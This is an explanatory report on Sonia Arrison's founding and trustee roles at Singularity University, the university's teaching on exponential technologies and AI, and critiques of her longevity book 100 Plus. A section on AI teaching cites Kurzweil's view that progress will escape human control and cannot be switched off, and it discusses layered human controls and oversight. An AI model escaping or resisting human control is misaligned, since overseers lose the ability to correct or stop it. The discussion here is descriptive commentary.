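# Sonia Arrison and Singularity University: Her Founding Role, Its Teaching and Its Critics

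## How Singularity University began and what part Sonia Arrison had in it

Singularity University (SU) is a teaching organisation in Silicon Valley that runs courses on fast-improving technologies such as artificial intelligence and gene sequencing. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008. It has never been an accredited university. It began as a non-profit and became a company in 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. Sonia Arrison, a writer on technology policy and longevity, was one of the early backers whom SU called Associate Founders, and she later became a trustee and an adviser. Her biographers often don't distinguish between these titles, and some shorten "Associate Founder" to "founder", so establishing which roles she held and when requires dated documents.

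Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean a coming period of technological change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He expects it to occur around 2045 and people to merge with their machines during it. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea widely known. Its argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next.

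Diamandis has a medical degree but made his career in private spaceflight. His biography in the National Academies' *Appendix B* lists the International Space University, which he co-founded in 1987, and Space Adventures, which has arranged private citizens' trips to the International Space Station. He also chaired the X PRIZE Foundation, which offers multimillion-dollar prizes for technical breakthroughs.

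Arrison's background was in policy. She became interested in the politics of the internet while studying political science at the University of Calgary in the 1990s, and earned a master's degree at the University of British Columbia. By the early 2000s she was director of technology studies at the Pacific Research Institute, a libertarian think tank in San Francisco. The Fraser Institute's *Sonia Arrison* lists her subjects there and later, including broadband competition, municipal Wi-Fi, internet taxes, electronic voting and biotechnology. The book that made her well known was *100 Plus*, about what much longer lives would do to society. It came out in 2011, three years after SU began.

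### From a book to a first class

Diamandis had the idea for SU. Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?* says that after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, he proposed over dinner "a new university aimed at educating the leaders of tomorrow". This is the institution's own polished account, but Diamandis gave the same origin at the time to the Los Angeles Times, in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). He and Kurzweil also discussed the concept on a conference panel, recorded as *The Conception of Singularity University* (Diamandis, 2008).

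The founding meeting took place on Saturday 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center, a government laboratory in Silicon Valley. Nicholas Carr, a technology writer who mocked the event on his blog Rough Type, wrote that a few dozen people met in a windowless conference room. Speakers included Kurzweil, Diamandis, Google co-founder Larry Page, Ames director Pete Worden, and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to defeat ageing. The organisers asked everyone to keep the plan confidential until they announced it. SU's launch release gives the date of this meeting as the founding date. A later release, SpaceRef's *Singularity University Appoints Visionary Philanthropist and Entrepreneur Naveen Jain to Board*, gives 2007, which fits the planning better than the founding.

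Kurzweil and Diamandis announced SU on 3 February 2009 at the TED conference in Long Beach, California. SU named Google as its first Corporate Founder and the International Space University as its model in a release that day, carried by SpaceRef as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009). Kurzweil became chancellor, and Diamandis became vice chancellor and chairman. SU leased space at Ames for its courses.

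The same release named Worden among SU's founders, as did NASA's own announcement. NASA later added a clarification to that announcement, explaining that Worden had hosted the September meeting and that he and his staff had advised the founders, but that no NASA employee helped run SU or had a financial interest in it (NASA, 2009). People used the word "founder" loosely around SU from the first day, which matters when interpreting Arrison's titles.

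The first summer course, the Graduate Studies Program (GSP), opened in June 2009 with 40 students, chosen from more than a thousand applicants. Diamandis wrote in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009) that they came from 13 countries. They worked for nine weeks towards a project that might improve the lives of a billion people within a decade. Tuition was $25,000. SU planned to take about 120 students the following year.

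### What an Associate Founder was

The best evidence on the title is SU's website as it stood in July 2009. A blogger copied large parts of it into a post, *Singularity University?* (2009), mainly to complain about the price. SU described a "Founders Circle" of people and companies who had "provided the start-up capital", grouped by how much they had given. Corporate Founders had given $250,000 or more, Associate Founders $100,000 or more, and Supporters between $5,000 and $100,000. SU listed Arrison as an Associate Founder.

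The title was therefore mainly a donor's title. SU also treated it that way in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches Inaugural Summer Program at Moffett Field*, announcing that sponsors had taken nearly all its "financial supporting positions" and that three Corporate Founder places were still open. If SU followed its own scale, Arrison contributed at least $100,000, but the exact sum is not public.

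Arrison may have contributed more than money. In the launch release, SU thanked the Associate Founders as a group for "philanthropic capital, time and key relationships", which may not apply equally to each member. There is some sign that Arrison gave time. She is listed among SU's academic faculty and advisers both on the copied website and in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Singularity University* (2009), a release from the day before the launch. But the website lists more than eighty people, including a Nobel laureate in physics and the author of *The 4-Hour Workweek*, and being listed is no proof that she taught anyone that summer. There is no specific evidence that she brought contacts to SU.

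Diamandis named twelve Associate Founders in his HuffPost piece, and the same twelve appear on the copied website. The descriptions below are SU's own from 2009, and the last column draws on its 2011 tax return.

| Associate Founder | SU's description in 2009 | Board role in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Moses Znaimer | Founder, MZ Media | none |
| Keith Kleiner | Founder, The Haymar Hedge Fund | none |
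| Barney Pell | Founder, Powerset | trustee |
| Klee Irwin | Founder, Irwin Naturals | none |
| Sonia Arrison | Senior Fellow, Pacific Research Institute | trustee |
| Dan Stoicescu | Founder, Sindan | none |
| Georges Harik | Distinguished Engineer, Google | none |
| Reese Jones | Founder, Netopia | treasurer |
| David S. Rose | Chief executive, Angelsoft | none |
| Sabiha Malik | Founder, Ideas for Humanity | none |
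| Peter L. Bloom | Managing Director, General Atlantic | none |
| Geoffrey Shmigelsky | Chief executive, Appien Logic | none |

Arrison is the only one of the twelve whom Singularity University identified by her position at a think tank. Most of the others had started or invested in companies.

Rob Nail, who became SU's chief executive in 2011, is also called an Associate Founder, though he is not among the twelve. Deutsche Telekom's biography, *Rob Nail*, lists him as "CEO and Associate founder", but he left his previous job only in 2009 and went surfing before he came to SU. Wikipedia's later list of Associate Founders includes him and Mariela Kleiner and leaves out Sabiha Malik. SU evidently kept giving people the title after the founding.

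Arrison may well have been at Ames in September 2008, since her name was on the list of backers less than five months later, but no participant's account or attendance list confirms it. Her title cannot show that she was there if Nail could become an Associate Founder without attending. Carr named only three of the few dozen people in the audience, including Barney Pell, so Arrison's omission is very weak evidence that she was absent.

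### When she was a trustee

Trustees governed SU, and their role was separate from the donor's title. In his 2009 piece, Diamandis thanked two trustees for coming to the opening week, Robert Richards and Michael Simpson, both from the International Space University. He mentioned Arrison only as an Associate Founder, but he was not listing the full board, so she may also have been a trustee.

The earliest firm date for Arrison as a trustee is 2011. American non-profits must name their board members on a yearly return, Form 990, and SU's return for that year is on Siviq, a website that republishes such filings. It lists "Sonia Arrison Senkut" (Senkut is her husband's surname) as an unpaid trustee who worked an average of two hours a week. Kurzweil's entry is the same, while Diamandis, the chairman, averaged eight hours. SU also reported that the sitting trustees elected new members, who needed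 the approval of 60% of them. Only three of the twelve Associate Founders had a board role that year, so a gift in 2009 did not guarantee a seat.

Biographies from about the same time agree with the form. Nikola Danaylov, who interviews futurists for his podcast and had met Arrison at SU, called her "a founder and a trustee" in Danaylov (2011), *Sonia Arrison*. Later on the same page he calls her "a founder, academic advisor, and trustee", the exact phrase in her publisher's note, Hachette Book Group's *Sonia Arrison*. The two texts should therefore count as one source, probably Arrison's own description of herself. Both omit the word "Associate", which the Fraser Institute kept.

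How long she served is less clear. The Org, an online directory of company staff, describes her in its entry *Sonia Arrison* as "Associate Founder And Advisor (frm Trustee For 9 Years)". The entry lists a job she began in September 2022, so it dates from then or later, and the abbreviated wording looks like her own. Since the nine years included 2011, they must have begun between 2008 and 2011 and ended between 2017 and 2020.

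SU became a company in the middle of Arrison's nine years on the board, and the old non-profit carried on separately as a small grant-making body. Cause IQ, a database of charities, lists the non-profit as the Ten To the Ninth Plus Foundation and still gives SU's web address for it. The new name recalls the billion people of the student project. Arrison may have spent part of the nine years on the foundation's board and not on any board of the teaching business. Later tax returns could show whether she did, but the 2011 return cannot.

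The evidence supports calling Arrison an Associate Founder who was a trustee by 2011, but not a "founding trustee". The earliest document identifying her as a trustee dates from about three years after the founding. She could have been one from the start, because a nine-year term beginning in 2008 or 2009 fits all the evidence above.

The end of her advisory role has no date either. An undated biography from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit on whose board she sits, lists her as an associate founder and adviser but no longer as a trustee. *About Sonia*, on her own website, lists "associate founder of Singularity University" in the paragraph that begins "Previously" and mentions neither her trusteeship nor her advisory role. The page also mentions her work for the investment firm Portfolia, so it probably dates from 2022 or later. By then she seems to have regarded SU as part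 of her past, even though The Org still listed her as an adviser.

### Her links to Kurzweil's circle

Arrison and Kurzweil sat on SU's board together in 2011, and both had ties to the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. The Lifeboat connection is weaker than it sounds. The foundation claimed Kurzweil, Arrison and about ten other people at SU as its own in a release on SU's launch, which it wrote to show how well connected it was. Kurzweil had given it money and joined its scientific advisory board early. The foundation did not say in the release what Arrison had done for it, if anything.

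Her connection with Diamandis is easier to see. He endorsed *100 Plus* on its back cover, signing as co-founder of SU and calling the book "a must read for anyone thinking about the future". De Grey, a speaker at the Ames meeting and another of SU's advisers, also endorsed the book. *100 Plus Reviews* on Arrison's website includes both endorsements and others from the geneticist George Church and the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but none from Kurzweil.

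The investor Peter Thiel wrote the book's foreword. He was an old friend of Arrison, who had introduced him to leading researchers on life extension and served on the board of his foundation. Their friendship did not come through SU, where Thiel was not a founder at any level.

Arrison and Kurzweil were colleagues on a board that took two hours of each one's week, but this did not amount to working together. No joint book, paper, company or research project is known, nor is any exchange between them about AI.

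### The Singularity Institute was a different body

Readers often confuse SU, which taught executives and students how to use new technologies, with the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit that studied the dangers of AI more capable than people. The Institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its best-known public event was a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

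The Institute and SU are easy to confuse because several people were involved in both. Ben Goertzel was the Institute's director of research and an adviser to SU. Diamandis and Kurzweil spoke at the Summit on 25 October 2008, five weeks after the meeting at Ames. According to Dharmendra Modha's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Bruce Klein and Susan Fonseca-Klein were among the people who ran the Summit. Diamandis thanked the couple the next summer for their work on SU's staff. Modha, an IBM researcher, spoke at both the Ames meeting and the Summit.

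Arrison spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011, while she was a trustee of SU. The Singularity Institute still ran the conference then. It sold the Summit and its own name to SU at the end of 2012.

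## What Singularity University taught about exponential technologies and AI

SU built its courses on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and on a lesson he and Diamandis drew from it, that people plan for steady change and so are surprised when change compounds. Kurzweil (2001) set out the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, seven years before SU began.

### The law of accelerating returns

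The argument goes like this:

1. People build each generation of technology with the tools of the last. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, Kurzweil wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), but they now design new ones on computers that work out many of the details.
2. Better tools speed up the next improvement, so performance multiplies by some factor in each period and doesn't just rise by a fixed amount.
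3. A technology that gets cheaper and more useful attracts more resources, which shortens the doubling time itself.
4. Every method eventually runs out of room. Inventors then move to a new one, and the growth continues.
5. In the end the tools include intelligence. Minds that are mostly machine redesign themselves to think better and faster, and progress outruns anything an unenhanced human can follow. This is the singularity.

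Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on the claim that a new method always takes over, because he agreed that particular exponential trends stop. He expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. But he counted the chip as the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and the growth continued through every change of method.

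Kurzweil also found that this growth was speeding up. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, so his points curved upwards even on a logarithmic graph, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. In 2024, however, he told Science Friday that the same kind of graph was "an absolutely straight line". His recent figure, on LifeArchitect's page *Ray Kurzweil*, is that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939. That is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, or one every 18 months on average.

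The founders' case is strongest in this more modest form. Computing has improved exponentially for more than eight decades, through wars and several complete changes of hardware, and a forecaster who predicted an end to this trend at almost any point would have been wrong. Critics dispute whether other technologies behave the same way, and for how long.

### Why doubling catches people out

If a technology doubles in performance at regular intervals, its performance after time t is

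P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/d)

where P₀ is the starting value and d is the doubling time. Kurzweil's usual illustration, which Business Insider quoted, is a walk of 30 steps. Thirty one-metre steps cover 30 metres. One metre doubled 30 times is about 1.07 million kilometres, nearly three times the distance to the Moon.

The table below starts with a performance of 1. The second column shows the forecast of a planner who expects the technology to improve by the same amount every year.

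| Years from now | Adding 1 a year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,024 | about 1,050,000 |

After five years the planner's forecast is slightly ahead of the technology that doubles every two years, so the planner has seen no sign that it will fall behind. After 20 years it is too low by a factor of almost 50. Futurists who correctly expect exponential growth can also make large errors. If they assume a doubling time of one year when it is two, their forecast will be too high by a factor of 1,024 after 20 years.

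Kurzweil's real-life example is the Human Genome Project. In *Expect exponential progress*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, he wrote that researchers had collected only 1% of the genome by the mid-1990s, halfway through the project. But the amount of data was doubling every year, and 1% needs fewer than seven doublings to reach 100%, so the project was on schedule. A straight-line forecast would have put the finish centuries away. People make this mistake, he told an audience at the Long Now Foundation in 2005, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

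He applied the same reasoning to progress as a whole. If its pace doubles every decade, he argued, the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The arithmetic works if each decade counts at its final pace. Ten years at double the 2001 rate, ten at four times that rate, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years. This estimate is much less reliable than the ones for computing, because progress in general has no agreed unit.

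Singularity University still uses Kurzweil's 2001 figure. *The world is accelerating*, its advertisement for an October 2026 course, promised 20,000 years of progress "in the next 100", and another of its pages credits Kurzweil with having done "the math". The figure hasn't changed in 25 years, which is consistent with a constant doubling time, because each century's progress is measured at the rate of its first year. But Kurzweil maintained in 2001 that the doubling was itself getting faster, and in that case the figure should have risen.

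In opening remarks that he repeated in HuffPost, Diamandis told the first students that humans evolved to think "locally" and "linearly", and that SU would teach them to think "globally" and "exponentially". The 2026 advertisement still presents this as a correction to people's intuitions about timing and denies that it is "technoptimism". That is fair as far as the arithmetic goes, because the table above applies equally to a technology that does harm.

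### From the summer course to the executive programme

The first Graduate Studies Program, a nine-week summer course in 2009, had 40 students, about two dozen of them with scholarships towards the $25,000 fee. Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009) is the best account of the course; its reporter visited in the fourth week and again for the graduation. For about the first three weeks, students had ten hours of lectures a day. Diamandis described one four-hour stretch in which Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet, talked about its origins, Ralph Merkle explained nanotechnology, and the astronaut Dan Barry discussed high-risk scenarios in space exploration. Students then specialised, and spent the last part of the summer in four teams, each working on a different billion-person project. SU set no tests or papers.

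An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity University* article from about 2012 lists ten subjects: forecasting; policy, law and ethics; entrepreneurship; computing; biotechnology; nanotechnology; medicine and neuroscience; AI and robotics; energy; and space.

Because of the ten-year limit, a team that wanted to reach a billion people had to start from existing technology. One team proposed Getaround, a service through which people could rent out their cars when they weren't using them, and in a weekend built an iPhone app that could find, unlock and start a car. Sarah Sclarsic, a medical student on the team, said they had chosen transport because, unlike cancer or poverty, it was a problem they knew how to attack. By the end of 2009 Getaround had raised $250,000. Another team, Acasa, wanted to print houses in concrete, and asked for $10 million and 16 months to prove the idea and build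 a prototype. A man in the audience called both numbers "optimistic". The other two teams worked on Xidar, a disaster-response system for handheld devices, and One Global Voice, which would let people build applications for the basic mobile networks common in poor countries.

The reporter noticed that every team showed an exponential curve in its presentation, but that the students cared more about starting businesses than about computing in 2045. Salim Ismail, the executive director, hadn't read any of Kurzweil's books. The reporter concluded that Kurzweil's name served mainly to attract attention and good teachers. This may understate the importance of the lectures, since the reporter was on campus for only part of the summer, but the four projects support the conclusion because none depended on technology that didn't yet exist.

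The summer course grew more slowly than planned, to 80 students in 2010 instead of the 120 Diamandis had announced. SU later lengthened it to ten weeks. In November 2009, SU also began selling three-day and ten-day courses to executives. The ten-day course cost $15,000 by about 2012. KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singularity University* describes a $12,000 session where about 80 people, including hackers, Defense Department officials and company executives, heard a dozen instructors. One of them, Andrew Hessel, told the class that anyone who could type could be a genetic engineer, since specialist firms would print DNA for 20 cents a letter. A student from the insurer State Farm was there to work out what such changes would mean for risk.

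The summer course cost about $400 a day and the ten-day executive course $1,500 a day. The executive course's five-day successor in 2026 costs $3,180 a day. Even without adjusting for inflation, these prices show a clear change in the type of customer.

### What students heard about AI

Neil Jacobstein and Raj Reddy, an eminent computer scientist, chaired the AI and robotics track. Jacobstein, who was also SU's president for a time, had advised companies and government agencies on AI, according to the Aspen Institute's *Neil Jacobstein*. The prominent AI researchers Peter Norvig and Sebastian Thrun were among SU's other faculty and advisers.

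Kurzweil chaired the forecasting track with the forecaster Paul Saffo, so his predictions had a place in the curriculum. He predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that people would be able to upload their minds into machines by 2045. He had derived the 2029 date in 1999 from his data on the price of computing. By his account, several hundred experts came to a conference at Stanford the next year to discuss it, and about 80% agreed that AI would reach human level but thought it would take a century.

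Kurzweil hasn't moved either date. He told Science Friday in 2024 that he still expected AI to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person, and added that most people now expected this sooner. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, that he was keeping to 2029 and still expected a merger with AI by 2045 that could multiply human intelligence a millionfold. Diamandis also plans around 2029. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, he advertised a May 2026 event where he proposed to discuss what the world will look like when human-level AI "arrives in 2029".

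Some teachers in 2009 made bolder predictions. Melanie Swan, a hedge-fund manager who taught a workshop on prediction models, told ten students that a full simulation of a human brain should be possible by 2018, and that backing up a person's mind might be possible even sooner. The Popular Science reporter saw the students nod and keep typing. Neither prediction had come true by 2018.

Forecasts like these raise the question of who will be in control, which Kurzweil addressed in 2001. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that our ability to shut it off is an illusion. He often debated Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to give up some dangerous lines of work. Kurzweil agreed with Joy about what would become possible but opposed giving up the research. He was hopeful because he expected people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence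 would still represent human civilisation. He thought it would look like a set of "transcendent servants" to people who stayed unenhanced. But predicting a merger gives engineers and legislators no guidance on how to make the outcome a good one.

Jacobstein gave a more practical answer in 2016 to a journalist at an SU summit in New Zealand, for New Atlas' *One Big Question*. He said developers should first verify that a program meets its formal specification. They should then test whether it is valid, because a program can meet its specification and still permit malicious behaviour. Next they should secure it against hackers. Finally, they should assume that something will go wrong anyway and build in many layers of control, "perhaps a dozen", so that people can recover when it does.

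He was wary of regulation, which he thought was slow and too often written by lawyers who don't understand the technology. But he didn't trust companies to regulate themselves either, and wanted whoever deploys an AI system to be responsible for what it does. He thought no simple set of rules would make an AI permanently moral, and he expected AI systems to pick up habits from people much as children do.

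This was a serious answer, and executives would have found it useful in an SU class. Its weak point is that Jacobstein relied on a comparison with the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which the defenders are at least as clever as the programs they fight. The interviewer had asked about an intelligence greater than our own, and a dozen layers of control help only if people can still operate them. Kurzweil's remark about the plug suggests that he thought they couldn't. It is also unclear from the interview how much class time Jacobstein spent on any of this, and the journalist had attended the summit as SU's guest.

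### AI in the courses of 2026

SU's main course is now a five-day programme for up to 120 senior managers, founders and officials at a hotel in Mountain View. It costs $15,900, runs from 8am to 9pm and requires no technical background. Much of it covers AI. The most recent group learned how AI works, how to deploy it, how to turn a group of AI users into a team, and how to redesign jobs around it. Rob Nail, a former chief executive of SU, led the session on redesigning jobs, which was subtitled "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love A.I." Kurzweil's idea of merging minds and machines now takes up only part of one session, on human biology.

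Safety and governance take up much less of the week, and how much depends on the speakers. The table compares three recent groups. Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort* gives the agenda for the earliest, and the June and November 2026 versions of *The Singularity Executive Program*, also from SU, give the other two. The earliest agenda is undated, but it includes a talk that SU elsewhere says was a hit in November 2025.

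| Group | Sessions closest to AI safety or governance |
|---|---|
| Probably November 2025 | "The AI Policy Playbook"; "Ethics & The Future of Governance"; an ethics negotiation; a workshop on inclusive automated decision-making |
| April 2026 | "Ethics and Safety for an Exponential Age"; a negotiation over innovation, privacy and social good; a workshop on AI and its builders' intentions |
| October 2026 | The same workshop on builders' intentions; a session on AI and other technologies as contests of national power |

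Nell Watson, an AI ethics writer and co-author of *Safer Agentic AI*, taught the April session on ethics and safety. It covered ways to keep human oversight as AI systems become more powerful and autonomous, which is closer to the worry about losing control than anything else in the table. SU also advertised the session for October, but noted that some of the listed sessions were only representative. The session is missing from the sample SU published afterwards, which has 25 entries for a course of 23 sessions and so probably doesn't leave out much.

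In the workshop on intentions, Alix Rübsaam, SU's head of research, has participants build an AI and then diagnose how it differs from what they meant to build. This may be closer to AI safety than its place in a business course suggests, since safety researchers call the large-scale version of this problem the alignment problem. But Rübsaam probably has in mind something closer to bias than to a system that escapes its makers' control, because her workshop for the earlier group was about making automated decisions inclusive.

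SU also lists an AI Bootcamp 2026 for leaders. Its South African partner runs a longer AI programme, with one day of teaching in each of four phases between July 2026 and June 2027. The October day covers AI strategy, operating models and "governance frameworks", according to TechSmart. Since the programme is about adopting AI across a business, "governance frameworks" most likely means a company's rules for its own use of AI.

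## Arrison's case for the institution's mission

Arrison gave her clearest statement about SU in a June 2010 *New York Times* article, "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday". She said people would wake up one day and find that doctors could regenerate a liver. She said this would happen very fast, and that "the role of Singularity University is to prepare people in advance". The reporter described SU and *100 Plus*, the book Arrison was still writing, as her attempts "to ready people for the inevitable".

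Salim Ismail, SU's executive director, gave a different account of its purpose the same day. In *The New York Times explained* (2010), a post on SU's blog, he accepted the article's facts but worried that it would distract readers from SU's core goal of applying accelerating technologies to its "grand challenges", global problems such as clean water and food. That summer's students would spend their first week with experts on those problems, hearing what people had already tried and what had failed, before the teaching turned to technology.

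Preparing people for a technology is different from using it to solve a problem. A teacher who wants to prepare people assumes the new liver will be available and asks who will pay for it and when its recipients will retire. One who wants to solve a problem starts with patients dying of liver disease and asks what would save most of them, which may be a hepatitis vaccine. Preparation is useful even if a technology turns out to do harm, but it is hard to measure. SU could count how many of the promised billion people a student project had reached, but not how many people a lecture had prepared.

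Ismail also made a case for preparation in the same post. He wrote that the technologies were probably coming "whether people like them or not", so someone should study their consequences. Even readers who thought the largest changes unlikely should agree, he argued, because the effects would be so great. This is a better argument than Arrison's remark to the newspaper because it doesn't depend on anything being inevitable. SU has since moved towards her version of its purpose, and the managers who pay for its executive programme mostly want to prepare their organisations for AI.

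Arrison gave no date for her liver prediction, so it can't have failed, but the sudden breakthrough she described hasn't happened. Patients with liver failure still depend on donated organs. In 2024 the company LyGenesis treated the first patient in a trial of donated liver cells, which doctors inject into a lymph node, hoping they will grow into a small second liver. Even if this works, the company will need years of further trials before it can sell the treatment. New medicines usually arrive this way, so the public gets a good deal of notice, which is a problem for Arrison's argument.

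### Why she expected much longer lives

Arrison, then 39, explained her reasoning at the Singularity Summit in October 2011, in a talk transcribed as *Coming Age of Longevity 100 Plus* (2022). Her premise was that life expectancy might reach 150 within her lifetime, and that people would stay healthy for most of those years.

By her figures, life expectancy was 43 in 1850 and close to 80 in 2011, a gain of just under three months a year. To reach 150 by her hundredth birthday, it would have to rise by almost 14 months a year, about five times as fast, so the historical trend is too slow to support the prediction. She used the trend more modestly, to answer people who think lifespan has a fixed ceiling. When a man in the audience asked how much of the gain came from fewer childhood deaths, she agreed that most of the early gains did, but said that since about 1950 people had also been living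 longer after 65.

Arrison argued that the acceleration would come from biology becoming an information technology. DNA is a code of four letters, she said, much as software is a code of ones and zeroes, and engineers who have read DNA can start to change it. The geneticist Cynthia Kenyon had made a couple of changes to the genes of worms, which then lived six times as long and stayed young longer. Surgeons could already grow some replacement organs, including bladders and windpipes.

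The argument is weakest where it moves from sequencing genes to lengthening life. Sequencing did become exponentially cheaper, but that only gives researchers more data. They still have to find a treatment against ageing and then wait a very long time to see whether the people who take it live longer. Some of her evidence also looks weaker now. In 2023 a Swedish appeal court convicted Paolo Macchiarini, the surgeon best known for transplanting engineered windpipes, of gross assault against three of his patients.

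About a decade after *100 Plus* came out, the longevity news site Lifespan.io raised some of the disappointments since then with Arrison in *Sonia Arrison: "Aging Is One of the Last Unifying Issues"*. Two treatments the book had been hopeful about, resveratrol (a compound found in red wine) and senolytics (drugs meant to clear worn-out cells from the body), had suffered setbacks, and American life expectancy had stopped rising. Arrison blamed the stall in life expectancy largely on social causes such as the opioid epidemic, which is fair, since overdose deaths don't measure progress in the laboratory. As for the failed treatments, she said that every industry has failures and that there were now "more shots on goal" than ever. That is a reason to expect a breakthrough eventually, but not necessarily soon. By then she had stopped predicting when it would come, and told the interviewer that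 making predictions about timing was "dangerous and not helpful".

She also presented this material at SU. A list of talks on her website, *Longevity talk at NOVUS, May 2015*, includes one at FutureMed, SU's course on medicine, on 7 February 2012. This is stronger evidence than the 2009 faculty list that she taught at SU.

### What longer lives would do to society

Most of *100 Plus* is about the consequences of longer lives. Arrison's main claim was that health produces wealth as well as resulting from it, because sick people work and invent less. She cited research comparing otherwise similar countries, in which five more years of life expectancy was associated with economic growth half a percentage point faster. Over 30 years, that would leave a country about 16% richer. She then asked what ten or twenty more years might do, but that can't be extrapolated from the research if the first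 few extra years matter most.

She also argued that innovators peak late. She said Leonardo was 51 when he painted the Mona Lisa and Benjamin Franklin was 78 when he invented bifocals. If people's health begins to fail at 40 or 50, she reasoned, keeping them well should produce more inventions. These examples are selective, and a list of mathematicians who excelled when young would support the opposite conclusion.

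The objection she met most often was overpopulation. She replied that population growth was already slowing, and that births matter far more than deaths, since a child can go on to have children while a person who doesn't die is only one person. The distinction is sound. If the number of births each year stays constant, a population settles at

N = B × L

where B is the number of births a year and L is the average lifespan. Raising L from 80 to 150 makes the population grow by almost 90% and then stop, whereas a rising birth rate compounds. But 90% is a lot more than the "little bit" of growth that Arrison allowed for, unless births fall considerably. She also told the audience that the world's population was projected to shrink by 2050 because fertility would be below replacement level. That was a mistake. A population can go on growing for decades after fertility falls that low, and for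 longer still if people stop dying at 80.

Her argument about pollution relied on the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to care about it. Britain put up with coal smoke and later cleaned it up. If nanotechnology or synthetic biology caused a new kind of pollution, she said, perhaps people would "put up with it for a little while" and then fix it. This argument fits poorly with her case for SU, whose whole point was to think about such problems beforehand, and it applies only to damage that people can undo.

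She took inequality more seriously. An Asian-American woman in New Jersey could expect to live to about 91, she said, and a Native American man in South Dakota to 58. She expected rich people to get the new treatments first and warned that there could be unrest if the poor had to wait too long, because they would believe they were fighting for their lives. She was hopeful because new technologies now spread faster. Electricity took 46 years to reach a quarter of the population and the internet took seven. She admitted that biotechnology might not follow the same path. These figures also don't show how long a technology takes to reach the last quarter of the population, which includes the people she was worried about. Later that month she reviewed *In Time*, a film in which the rich live for centuries while the poor die young, and wrote on her blog that it "gets everything wrong" about a longer-lived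 society.

### How reviewers received the book

*100 Plus* was a national bestseller, and Arrison's website carries favorable extracts from its reviews. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer found her "sunny outlook" infectious, and New Scientist's called the book the most comprehensive treatment they had seen of how life extension would affect society and the economy. But Arrison chose the extracts, and she left out the Journal's headline, a warning of trouble for Social Security and Medicare. Some of the other praise came from people she knew through SU. Ben Goertzel, an SU adviser, congratulated her on a book that would suit both newcomers and people who already knew the subject, as she reported in *Ben Goertzel's Review of 100 Plus*.

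The harshest review appeared in the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative quarterly. The reviewer accused Arrison, a trustee of SU, of "linear extrapolation" and of solving every problem with a chain of correlations. In the reviewer's account, she reasoned that longer lives go with wealth, wealth with education, and education with concern for the environment, so longer lives must be good for the environment. The reviewer countered that graduates earn more partly because other people aren't graduates, so sending everyone to college won't give everyone a graduate's salary. Similarly, kickers score more points than linemen, but nobody would field an American football team of kickers.

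This criticism is right about the method, and it also applies to the growth figures above. But the reviewer went too far in claiming that every problem Arrison touched turned into a straw man. She told the Summit that she began her chapter on religion expecting faith to decline as people lived longer, but changed her mind when she found that about 90% of the world had stayed religious while life expectancy doubled.

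The reviewer's deeper complaint was moral. Arrison had quoted the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to parents designing their children because doing so shows a wish for mastery and "fails to appreciate the gifted character of human powers". She answered that dying at 80 is no more of a gift than dying at 150. The reviewer rightly thought she had missed the point, since Sandel was writing about an attitude, not a number of years. Her reply to people who call long life unnatural has the same gap. She pointed out that living to 80 would have seemed unnatural in 1850, but this shows only that no particular lifespan is natural. However, the reviewer, who recommended "an acceptance that we are only human", didn't explain why that acceptance should rule out a regenerated liver but allow antibiotics. Without that explanation, Arrison has the stronger argument about medicine, whatever one thinks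 of designing children.

### Regulators and politicians

Arrison's position went beyond the libertarian call to arms against regulators and bioethicists that the Claremont reviewer found in *100 Plus*. At the Summit she asked governments, as well as companies and philanthropists, to pay for research on ageing, and she wanted journalists and teachers to make the field respectable. Longer lives would come anyway, she said, but without this support they would come more slowly, "and we might not be around to take advantage of it". Preparing people for the change was also meant to hasten it, because public awareness would attract money for research and so bring treatments sooner.

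By the time of the Lifespan.io interview, Arrison complained that policy and regulation hadn't kept up with the science, which she blamed mostly on ignorance. She had become chair of the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, a non-profit whose tax status lets it lobby politicians directly. It planned to keep a database of which politicians favoured longevity. She thought conservatives would like the economic and military advantages of a healthier workforce, and the left could spend the savings on education.

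Arrison also has a financial interest in the outcome. According to the Foresight Institute, Peter Thiel persuaded her to turn her articles on longevity into a book, and she later became a major investor in the field instead of writing another. Looser rules would probably help the companies she backs, though that doesn't make her wrong about the rules.

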